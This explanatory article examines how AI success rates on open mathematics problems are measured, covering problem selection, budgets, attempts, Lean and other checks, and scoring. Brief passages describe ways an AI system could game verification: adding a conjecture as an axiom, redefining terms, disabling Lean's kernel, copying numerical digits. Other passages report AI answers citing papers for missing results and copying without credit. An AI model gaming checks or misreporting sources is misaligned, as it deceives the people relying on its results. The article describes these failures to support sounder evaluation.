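# How often AI systems solve open research problems in mathematics, and how the rate differs between subfields

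## Open problems, subfields and what a success rate measures

An open problem in mathematics is a question that nobody has completely answered. Mathematicians have long kept lists of such problems, some with cash prizes. Since late 2025, AI systems have resolved problems from these lists, at first obscure ones and, by November 2026, some of the most famous in mathematics. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text and then produces prose and computer code on request. Such systems can certainly solve open problems, but it is much less clear how often they succeed when given one, or whether the rate differs between subfields such as number theory and geometry. A list of solved problems is not enough to determine either.

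### Conjectures and the ways to settle them

Many open problems are conjectures, precise statements that nobody has proved or disproved and that their proposers usually believe. Resolving a problem means proving or disproving the statement as posed, or supplying the object or value the problem asks for.

The most familiar kind of solution is a proof, a chain of logical steps that covers every case at once. For example, to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. The argument applies to infinitely many pairs, which checking examples could not do.

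A conjecture about every case can also be disproved by a single counterexample, a case where it fails. For example, the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every non-negative whole number n fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, although it gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39.

Other problems require a construction, meaning an object with stated properties. One example is to find four whole numbers from 1 to 7 such that all the sums of two of them, including each number added to itself, are different. The set 1, 2, 5, 7 works, because its ten sums are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. Mathematicians call this a Sidon set. A short program can check any proposed answer, however hard it was to find.

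In the last kind of problem, the goal is to find a number, such as the size of the largest Sidon set between 1 and 7. The set above shows that this size is at least four, which is a lower bound. For the upper bound, the differences between members of a Sidon set must all be different, because two equal differences would produce two equal sums. Five numbers form ten pairs, but only six differences (1 to 6) are available, so five is impossible. The upper bound is therefore also four, which makes four the exact value.

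Often the known lower and upper bounds on an answer don't meet. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which introduces a benchmark, or fixed test set, of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ruling out 5 would be a new theorem but would not solve the problem.

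The four ways overlap. A counterexample is an object that someone has to construct, and the search for an object can end with a proof that none exists. This matters for measurement because a program that tests constructions can confirm that an object works but can't confirm that none exists. Adamczewski and Bloom also mention a fifth possibility, that the usual axioms of mathematics may be too weak to prove or disprove a given conjecture.

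### The subfields

arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers ahead of publication, sorts mathematics into 32 categories, and "subfield" here means a branch in that sense. These are the ones a reader needs most.

| Subfield | What it studies |
|---|---|
| Combinatorics | Finite arrangements: counting them, networks of points and links (graphs), patterns that large collections cannot avoid |
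| Number theory | Whole numbers, primes, and equations with whole-number solutions |
| Group theory | Symmetries and the rules for combining them |
| Commutative algebra | Number-like systems with addition and multiplication |
| Algebraic geometry | Shapes that polynomial equations define |
| Metric geometry | Distances, packings, convex bodies and sets of points |
| Differential geometry | Curved spaces, by means of calculus |
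| Geometric topology | Knots, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives, up to stretching |
| Analysis of PDEs | Partial differential equations, which describe heat, waves and the flow of fluids |
| Functional analysis | Infinite-dimensional spaces whose points are often functions |
| Classical analysis | Series, integrals, approximation and special functions |
| Probability | Random processes |
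| Logic | What axioms can prove and what programs can compute |

"Geometry" and "analysis" each cover very different problems, so a claim that AI is good at geometry means little unless it specifies which kind. A question about how many pairs among n points lie one unit apart is geometry, and so is a question about the solution sets of polynomial equations in ten variables, but the first needs almost no specialist vocabulary and the second needs vocabulary that takes years to learn. Analysis ranges from inequalities about sums to the behaviour of turbulent fluids.

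The borders between subfields are also a matter of judgement. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of several AI systems on ten problems from working mathematicians, lists one problem under discrete geometry and another under metric geometry, while arXiv puts both in the same category. Its first five problems have five different labels. When a label has only one problem, a system can only score 0% or 100% on it, so a small test spread across many subfields provides almost no evidence about any one of them.

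### The success rate as a fraction

A success rate is the number of problems a system resolves divided by the number it attempts. Suppose a company announces ten solutions without saying how many problems its system attempted. The rate is 50% if the system attempted twenty problems, but 0.5% if it attempted two thousand.

Announcements seldom include the number of problems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, adds that nobody can work out the average cost of a solution without the list of attempted problems either. The mathematician Terence Tao made much the same complaint earlier that year in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, describing scattered successes among many unreported failures.

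The missing denominator, the number of problems attempted, distorts comparisons between subfields even more. If a laboratory solves 20 of 1,000 problems in combinatorics and 2 of 10 in topology, its list of solved problems will contain ten times as many from combinatorics, even though its success rate is 2% there and 20% in topology.

Even the number of problems solved can be hard to establish. For one large release of results by OpenAI in October 2026, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, while Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) counts 706 significant results. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites Quanta's figure of 377 results. Papers, results and resolved open problems are different units, and a success rate needs to count open problems in both its numerator and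 its denominator.

### Lean and Mathlib

A person or a program also has to decide whether an answer is right. Much of the recent evidence relies on Lean, a programming language and proof checker that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) traces to 2013. Lean checks formal proofs, which Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines as proofs that have passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In an ordinary paper, the author skips steps that a trained reader can fill in.

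Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, describes how to write a proof in the Lean language. The user imports definitions and known theorems from a library, writes the new statement, and then proves it using tactics, which are commands that carry out common kinds of step. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, determines whether the proof is accepted. Since any program can have bugs, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends also running important proofs through several independently written checkers.

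Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement of a theorem, but not that the statement expresses what its author intended. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write the Lean version for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Lean would accept this as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it would pass, because a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation and makes the statement false. A more worrying mistake is to turn a hard statement into an easy true one, because Lean will then accept a proof of the wrong theorem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an accepted proof doesn't by itself show that the formal statement matches the intended problem, or that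 the result is new.

Nearly all such work starts from Mathlib, a shared library. It already contains the fact about odd numbers above, so anyone who needs that fact can cite it by name. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) puts the library at over two million lines of code, covering most undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems.

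That coverage is uneven, which affects success rates. A question about whole numbers or finite graphs usually takes only a few lines of Lean to state. But Xena reports that a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library lacked the definitions. A test that accepts only Lean proofs will therefore tend to leave out problems from such areas. When it does include one, the system may have to rebuild standard background results before it can write its own argument. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores on their benchmark may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

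### Attempts and budgets

In Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up, the model worked on open problems inside a sealed computer environment with a command line, a text editor, Lean with Mathlib, software for algebra and numerical calculation, and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It could hand subtasks to other copies of a model, keep notes, and check how much time and money it had left. It kept proposing, testing and revising until it had a proof that passed the check or reached a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time.

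An attempt is one run of a system on one problem, from when it receives the problem until it finishes or runs out of budget. The budget is the limit on the money, hours or rounds of work the run may use. A single attempt can include many failed drafts. For example, *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which one part writes a proof and another criticises it, in repeated rounds. In its final run of ten problems, the developers allowed up to 200 rounds within 24 hours, at a recorded cost of about $213 per problem. Some problems seem to have needed several rounds of criticism before the system marked them as solved.

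The success rate can depend on the budget. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 Erdős conjectures within the $300 limit, a rate of 3%. In the same run it also disproved a third conjecture, but this cost $405. It exceeded the limit because its real prices, unpublished at the time, were about double what the testers had assumed. The testers left this result out of the score. With a $500 limit, the same work would have counted as 3 out of 68.

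The number of attempts matters at least as much. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a Lean benchmark for applied mathematics, uses the standard notation, in which pass@1 is the share of problems a system solves in a single attempt and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A system with a one-in-ten chance on every problem would score 10% at pass@1 and about 97% at pass@32. *CAM-Bench* uses 32 attempts for its main comparison.

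Most open problems have a near-zero chance of being solved, however many attempts are made. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave the same model further attempts, some with larger budgets and altered settings, its total rose from 2 conjectures to 5. Two of the three additional conjectures were each solved in only one of three attempts. Another 56 remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each. The original benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Both 2 of 68 and 5 of 68 are correct figures for the same model, but either is incomplete without the number of attempts and the budget.

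Human help also makes a success rate harder to interpret. According to Torres, Quanta contrasted OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with the months of repeated, expert-guided work behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to say how many attempts were made in those months, or how much of the success was due to the system alone.

### From autumn 2025 to November 2026

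The early results were modest. According to Lean's project timeline, a Lean proof with AI-written code resolved problem 707 in the catalogue of Erdős problems in October 2025. That same month, Ernest Ryu of UCLA began working with ChatGPT on a 42-year-old question about an optimization method and had a proof within days, Quanta Magazine reported. In November 2025, a team published results on 67 problems from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, AI models solved more than half of the ten research questions, with varying amounts of human help.

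AI systems began resolving the better-known problems in the spring of 2026. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and on 1 August OpenAI released AI results on ten further problems. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the company had fully formulated the solution in Lean. OpenAI's mass release of papers followed in October. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)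 certified that it was correct.

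## Choosing the problems and the conditions of the attempt

Two similar tests can give very different success rates if they use different problems. In August 2026, *OEIS Open* reported that AI had resolved 30% of its 492 conjectures at $50 per attempt, and 44% of a subset at $200. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a similar test on 68 Erdős conjectures and found a best score of only 3% at $300. The *OEIS Open* conjectures were about integer sequences and few people had studied them, whereas Bloom had picked the Erdős conjectures for their difficulty and interest.

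### Where the problems come from

A public catalogue is the easiest source of problems. Bloom began collecting Erdős's questions in 2023, and by August 2026 his website listed 652 open problems and 565 solved ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Anyone can attempt the same list, and no AI company chose what is on it. But a catalogue mixes famous problems with ones that hardly anybody has tried. Terence Tao writes on a wiki page tracking AI work on the Erdős problems that their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to the news site The Decoder. A success rate for the whole catalogue therefore depends heavily on how many neglected problems are left in it, and could fall as AI systems solve those problems, even if the systems get no worse.

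By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old papers, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Yet when Bloom chose his 68 conjectures in August 2026, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Conjectures from recent papers give a better picture of what mathematicians are asking now. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown et al., 2026) randomly sampled 200 recent arXiv papers containing conjectures, most of them posted since February 2026. It took one conjecture from each, so papers with many conjectures got no extra weight. New conjectures are less likely to have solutions in a model's training data, but nobody knows how hard they are, since an author may state a conjecture after years of failed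 attempts or in passing.

Random sampling also draws more problems from subfields where mathematicians often state conjectures. Most of Jenne and colleagues' pool came from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. Probability and the analysis of PDEs both produce more papers than number theory or algebraic geometry, but fewer conjectures.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew on older literature for a wider range of problems in *OpenProblemBench*, which has 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, dating from Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 to a question first posted in 2025. They favoured problems whose proposed solutions are comparatively easy to check. Four AI judges credited GPT-6 Astra with solving between 11% and 18% of the problems, with an average of 14%. The rate on Bloom's conjectures was 3%, but the difference may not be due only to the problems, because an AI judge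 may accept an argument that Lean would reject.

Another option is to ask researchers which questions they want answered. A solution then matters to somebody, and an expert can say how much work has already gone into the problem. But some questions may have no answer of the kind requested. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an estimated 10–40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark built this way, are unsolvable. If the true figure is 40%, even a perfect system could score only 60%.

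Solved but unpublished problems avoid this difficulty, because their authors already have a solution and know how hard it was to find. But these problems aren't strictly open, and a high score on them is weak evidence of how a system would do on problems that experts have failed to solve. The solutions are also hard to keep secret. Scientific American reported that in the first round of First Proof, which uses such problems, the mathematician Martin Hairer had overlooked a partial proof of his own problem on an archived copy of his website.

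### Confirming that a problem is open

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but people had solved all ten long before. The episode began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's website. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers from which every large enough number can be made by adding at most r members. Sawhney thought it looked too approachable to still be open, so he gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and together they searched for solutions to every problem the site listed as open.

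Sawhney and Sellke describe the search in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Each prompt contained a link to a problem or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to look online for a solution or partial progress even though the problem was labeled "open". GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others.

Some of these papers were very hard to find by ordinary means. The paper that settles problem 515, on integrals along a path in the complex plane, mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different vocabulary. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

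Sellke's post about the search described the problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then claimed in a post that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems and made partial progress on another 11. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, The Decoder reported.

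Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, complained that the model had simply copied answers from the internet. This understates the value of the search, which saved mathematicians from working on problems that were already solved. But she was right that these weren't new solutions, so a success rate for open problems should exclude the ten problems from both the numerator and the denominator.

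The same mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that problem 707, whose disproof in Lean was among the early results of autumn 2025, also had a counterexample in a paper that Marshall Hall published decades before Erdős posed the problem.

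On his wiki page, Tao treats the "open" labels on Erdős problems as provisional, since a solution may already exist in a paper that nobody has connected with the problem. He also warns that some problems are misworded, which can make them far easier than Erdős intended, and that most failed attempts go unreported.

Feng and colleagues' own experiment illustrates how much these things matter. In December 2025 they ran an agent based on Google's Gemini model on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. The agent's built-in checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They judged 63 technically correct, but 50 of these answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because the agent had misinterpreted a technical term. Of the other 13, nine solved problems that already had solutions in the literature, two settled only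 part of a problem, and two were full solutions that seemed to be new. The same experiment could give a success rate of 9% (63 of 700), 1.9% (13 of 700) or 0.3% (2 of 700).

The team spent longer searching the literature than checking the mathematics. The search reduced their count of new solutions, including partial ones, from nine to four. They suspect that people had found even these four before but never thought them worth publishing.

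An expert search was impractical for thousands of conjectures, so Jenne and colleagues used language models. GPT-5 Mini first labelled each conjecture as open or not. The stronger GPT-5.4 then checked 2,261 that had been labelled open and rejected 337 (15%). An expert might well have rejected more.

Some of the chosen problems were also misstated. GPT-5.6 Sol refuted one conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another model answer gave a graph with one vertex as a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. Such an answer may help an author correct a paper, but it shouldn't count as a solution to the intended problem.

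A problem can also stop being open while a test is under way. Solutions to two problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), a benchmark in algebraic combinatorics, were published while the paper was being prepared. A benchmark should therefore give the date on which each problem was known to be open. Later models may learn the new solutions in training, and Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any problem solved before a model's training data ends, then comparing all models on the rest.

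### Budget, attempts, human help and web access

Once the problems are settled, the testers have to decide what the system may use. Three tests from 2026 made quite different choices.

| Test | Money or time per problem | Attempts | Web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Up to $300 and 72 hours | One | None, but an offline collection of papers |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 12 hours, with no fixed limit on text processed | One | None |
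| Jenne and colleagues | Median cost of $0.97, $0.41 and $1.71 for the three attempts | Up to three | First attempt only |

A large budget is better for finding out what a system can do at all, and a small one for finding out what a mathematician could afford to try routinely. With a limit of $200 instead of $300, GPT-6 Astra would have solved none of Bloom's conjectures, because its two successes cost $218 and $247.

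Extra attempts also raise the rate. Jenne and colleagues had candidate answers to 41% of their conjectures after one attempt, 54% after two and 62.5% after three. These are upper limits, because only AI models reviewed the answers, and they rejected about one in six. Each new attempt used a stronger model, which also received the previous model's failed work, so we can't infer from the increase what three independent attempts by one model would achieve.

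Human help is harder to describe in a table. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price then gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot for checking and repeated this until he had an answer that looked workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, so he wasn't supplying the ideas. Still, a person was guiding the work, and a plain prompt might have produced fewer solutions.

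Jenne and colleagues avoided this by using standard prompts with no mathematical hints for particular problems. Allowing help is also reasonable if the aim is to measure what a mathematician can do with a model, as long as the rate is reported as their joint result.

The argument for allowing web access is that mathematicians read papers when they work on a problem, so a system without them is at an artificial disadvantage. But a system with web access may find an existing solution instead of producing one, as GPT-5 did in October 2025, or may get distracted. When Jenne and colleagues allowed web access, the model made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture, and some answers seemed to be more a review of the literature than an attempt to solve the problem. The researchers turned web access off for the later attempts.

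So far, access to the literature seems to make little difference to the number of full solutions. Li and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-Max on the same 82 problems with and without the web, and an AI judge counted five solutions each time, though only two were to the same problems. With web access, the number of answers with substantial partial progress rose from 59 to 68. But changing the software that ran the model, with the web off both times, lowered the number of solutions from seven to five and substantial partial answers from 68 to 59. With one attempt per problem in each condition, differences of this size could easily be chance.

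In *OEIS Open*, an offline collection of papers made no difference to accuracy either, but such a collection is still a sensible compromise. Adamczewski and Bloom's collection stops at 2022, so it can't contain a more recent solution, although it could contain an old one that everybody has missed.

### Five weaknesses in the public evidence

Most announced results come from outside tests of this kind. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, objects that researchers have mostly not gathered the evidence under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list four weaknesses that he identified:

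- **Reporting bias.** People announce successes and leave out failures.
- **Undisclosed cost.** Readers often don't learn how many attempts a result took or how much computing power it used.
- **Human guidance.** Mathematicians may have steered the system towards the solution to an unknown degree.
- **Contamination.** Much of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

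Fifth, they add that laboratories don't test different models on the same problems. When a new model solves an old problem, it may be better than its predecessors, or it may just be the first one anyone tried on that problem.

A test with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human guidance deals with all of these except contamination. Using open problems reduces that risk, but a model can still have learned most of a solution in training. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 205 resembled a heuristic argument a user had posted on Bloom's website, and that its solutions to three other problems seemed to draw on earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. They call the danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model repeats what it learned in training without giving credit. There is no clear boundary between this and ordinary mathematical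 work, since mathematicians also solve problems by adapting known arguments.

Disclosing the number of problems attempted is a big improvement, but it isn't enough. OpenAI said that it had given its model about 4,000 problems for its October 2026 release, and it sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that the 372 include results that only make substantial progress on a problem. The share of problems resolved must be lower than 9% if any of them fall short of a full solution.

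### A checklist for announced rates

Jiang and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for AI research in mathematics that also covers reproducibility and outside review. For a success rate, these are the main things to find out:

1. Who chose the problems, and did they fix the list before seeing any results?
2. Who checked that the problems were open, how thoroughly, and on what date?
3. Do the answers address what the problems' authors meant, or only a mistake in the wording?
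4. Does the denominator include every problem attempted, including those the system gave up on?
5. Which model and software did the testers use, and when does the model's training data end?
6. How much money and time could the system spend on each problem, and how many attempts did it get?
7. What did people contribute apart from a standard prompt?
8. Could the system search the web or a collection of papers?
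9. Who or what checked the answers, and does the numerator include partial results?
10. How did other models do on the same problems under the same conditions?

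## Checking an answer and deciding how much credit it earns

A system's success rate depends partly on how the testers check its answers and how they score partial successes. The four main ways to check an answer are a proof in Lean, a program that tests a construction, review by expert referees, and judgment by other AI models. These methods miss different mistakes and suit different subfields.

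### Lean proofs

Lean is very unlikely to accept a wrong proof by accident, but an AI system may try to get round the check, for example by adding the conjecture itself as an axiom, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switching off Lean's kernel. To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. It accepts a submission only if the statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to those in the testers' own copy, the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and the whole proof passes the kernel again from scratch.

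A proof that passes a formal check is about as certain as anything in mathematics, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, a library of formalised open problems that Google DeepMind maintains. Software wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. Checking a statement is much less work than refereeing a proof, because a statement may be a few lines long when its proof runs to thousands.

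Because of the gaps in Mathlib, the method favours combinatorics and elementary number theory. In other subfields, a model is more likely to find a good argument but reach its spending limit before it can write it in Lean, in which case it scores the same as a model that found no argument.

The bias comes from the work that formalisation takes, and enough computing power can overcome it. In September 2026 an OpenAI system found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which belong to the analysis of PDEs, where formal proofs are usually laborious. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the proof in another 17 hours. But few testers have the computing power of a leading laboratory.

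### Programs that test a construction

If a problem asks for a mathematical object, a program can often check a proposed answer with very little effort. Writing the program takes more work, because each problem needs its own and mistakes are easy to make. Adamczewski and Bloom report that FrontierMath: Open Problems, the benchmark of questions collected from researchers, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

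Some programs also accept evidence that falls short of a proof. HorizonMath, another benchmark of mostly unsolved problems, includes questions that ask for an exact formula for a quantity. Its program accepts a formula if the result matches a very precise numerical value. A system could cheat by copying out the digits, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. A formula that isn't copied digits could still match every digit in the test and be wrong, and HorizonMath's developers describe the accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

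This method favours combinatorics and metric geometry, where many problems can be solved by finding a graph or a set of points. It excludes most open problems in mathematics, which require a proof of a general statement. A high score on a test that uses this method is therefore weak evidence of how well AI systems perform in subfields like algebraic geometry or topology.

### Expert referees

Referees can read an ordinary proof in any subfield, and they notice flaws that no program checks for. For *First Proof Second Batch*, 30 mathematicians graded 39 AI solutions, with two or three referees for each solution. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names so that the referees didn't know which system had produced them. They asked the referees to give the most weight to correctness, but also to comment on novelty, exposition and citations.

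The referees found that the AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes with the claim that a key step followed from "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers for results that those papers didn't contain. Several solutions to one problem took phrases, terminology and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. A Lean check would have exposed the missing steps but not the copying.

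Referees can overlook errors too, and their grades are partly a matter of opinion. Some of the First Proof referees had to ask the editors where the boundaries between grades lay. But the main drawback of refereeing is the time it takes, since a new group of specialists has to repeat the work for every new system.

Refereeing can cover any subfield with willing specialists. However, First Proof only took problems with a known proof of at most eight pages, and limited AI solutions to 12 pages. Such limits make refereeing practical, but they favour subfields where a worthwhile result fits into a few pages over those where even a modest theorem needs long technical preparation.

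### AI judges

AI judges are the easiest to use on a large scale. Li and colleagues had four models review each of 574 answers. At First Proof's ratio of referees to answers, that would have required about 440 experts. AI judges can also read proofs in ordinary prose, so a test doesn't have to leave out the subfields that Mathlib covers poorly.

Nobody knows how often the judges are wrong, because open problems have no reference solutions. Li and colleagues told their judges to assess each argument as written, without filling in missing steps. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol credited GPT-6 Astra with 15 solutions and Kimi K3 credited it with 13, while GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each credited it with nine.

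GPT-5.6 Sol also gave both OpenAI models in the test more credit than any other judge did, and gave the other five models less. It credited GLM-5.3 with one solution, while the other judges credited it with five or six. GPT-5.6 Sol may be biased towards models with similar training, or it may be better at finding the errors in weaker answers. Expert verdicts on the same answers would help settle which.

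There is some evidence that AI checkers accept too many wrong answers. In Feng and colleagues' December 2025 experiment, mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 answers that the AI checker had passed, and found 137 of them wrong. Newer models are probably better at checking, but several AI judges may still agree on a wrong verdict, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. The safest use of AI checkers at present is to throw out bad answers before an expert or Lean checks the rest.

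### Full, partial and matched credit

An answer earns full credit if it meets every requirement of the problem as posed. It earns partial credit if it is new and correct but settles only part of the problem, for example by proving a special case or a better bound. It earns matched credit if it only equals the best known result or reaches an answer people already had.

The Hadwiger–Nelson colouring problem, whose answer is 5, 6 or 7, illustrates all three kinds of credit. A proof that the answer is 6 would earn full credit, and a proof that it isn't 5 would earn partial credit. A new way to colour the plane with seven colours would earn only matched credit, because mathematicians already know that seven are enough.

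Matched credit can reflect very different achievements. In a construction problem, a system that equals the record may have learned the record-holding object in training. In First Proof, even a flawless answer only matches the contributor's solution, but that solution was unpublished, so the system had nothing to copy. On a problem about stochastic PDEs (PDEs with random terms), one system found a correct proof by a new approach that impressed the referees. Recording whether the matched result was public before the attempt would help distinguish these cases.

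Published tests and announcements use quite different scoring rules.

| Rule | Where it is in use | What counts as success | What happens to other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove or disprove | Adamczewski and Bloom | A Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation | No credit |
| Solved, partial or unsolved | Li and colleagues | An answer that establishes everything the problem asks for | Partial results are trivial, nontrivial or breakthrough |
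| Referee verdicts | First Proof | "Essentially flawless" or "requires minor revisions" | "Requires major revisions" and "should be rejected" both fail |
| Equals or improves | Construction problems, such as those given to AlphaEvolve | A better value than the best known one | An equal value is a match |
| Resolves or makes substantial progress | OpenAI's release of October 2026 | A solution or a substantial advance | Both go into the same total |

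The prove-or-disprove rule is the clearest, but it doesn't measure how close a system came. Li and colleagues try to measure this by sorting partial progress into three grades. A trivial result is an easy special case or a direct application of a standard method. A nontrivial result covers a meaningful family of cases, improves a bound, or reduces the problem to something easier. A breakthrough removes a central obstacle.

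Judges find these grades hard to apply consistently. Given the same answers in which Kimi K3 hadn't solved the problem, different judges counted between 56% and 90% of them as nontrivial or breakthrough progress. A rate that includes substantial partial progress is therefore much less reliable than a count of full solutions.

First Proof's verdicts measure something different from partial credit, though the two look similar. A solution that "requires major revisions" is a seriously flawed attempt at the whole problem. It may be a promising start, but it hasn't yet established anything, whereas a correct proof of a special case is a finished result that other mathematicians can use.

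A weakness of the "improves" label is that it covers improvements of any size. A change in the sixth decimal place of a bound counts the same as one that nearly closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds. An improvement settles the problem only if the new bound meets the one on the other side, so most improvements deserve partial credit.

### Difficult cases

Problems with several parts can inflate the count of solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose AI agent resolved nine of 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12. Problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set, which can mean several things. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another. The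 question is still open for a third, although Bloom's website now lists the problem as solved.

A solve rate can count either statements or problems, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same unit. For a rate per problem, the simplest rule is to count each problem once and give full credit only if the answer settles every part.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark splits the Hadwiger–Nelson problem into three conjectures, which say that the answer is 5, 6 and 7 respectively. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three and count as three successes, while a proof that it isn't 5 would count as one success even though the original problem would remain open. The benchmark's percentages are therefore rates per conjecture, and its 68 conjectures cover 65 problems.

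When a system settles a weaker variant of a problem, the credit depends on whether it proved or disproved the variant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a weaker variant would allow up to four. A proof of the variant would leave Goldbach's conjecture open, so it would earn partial credit at most. But an even number that isn't the sum of four or fewer primes isn't the sum of two either, so a counterexample to the variant would also refute Goldbach's conjecture and earn full credit.

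Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent resolved only a variant of problem 138 that Erdős had also posed, and the problem itself is still open. For problem 26, the agent disproved a weaker variant due to the mathematician Tenenbaum, a stronger result than the original problem required.

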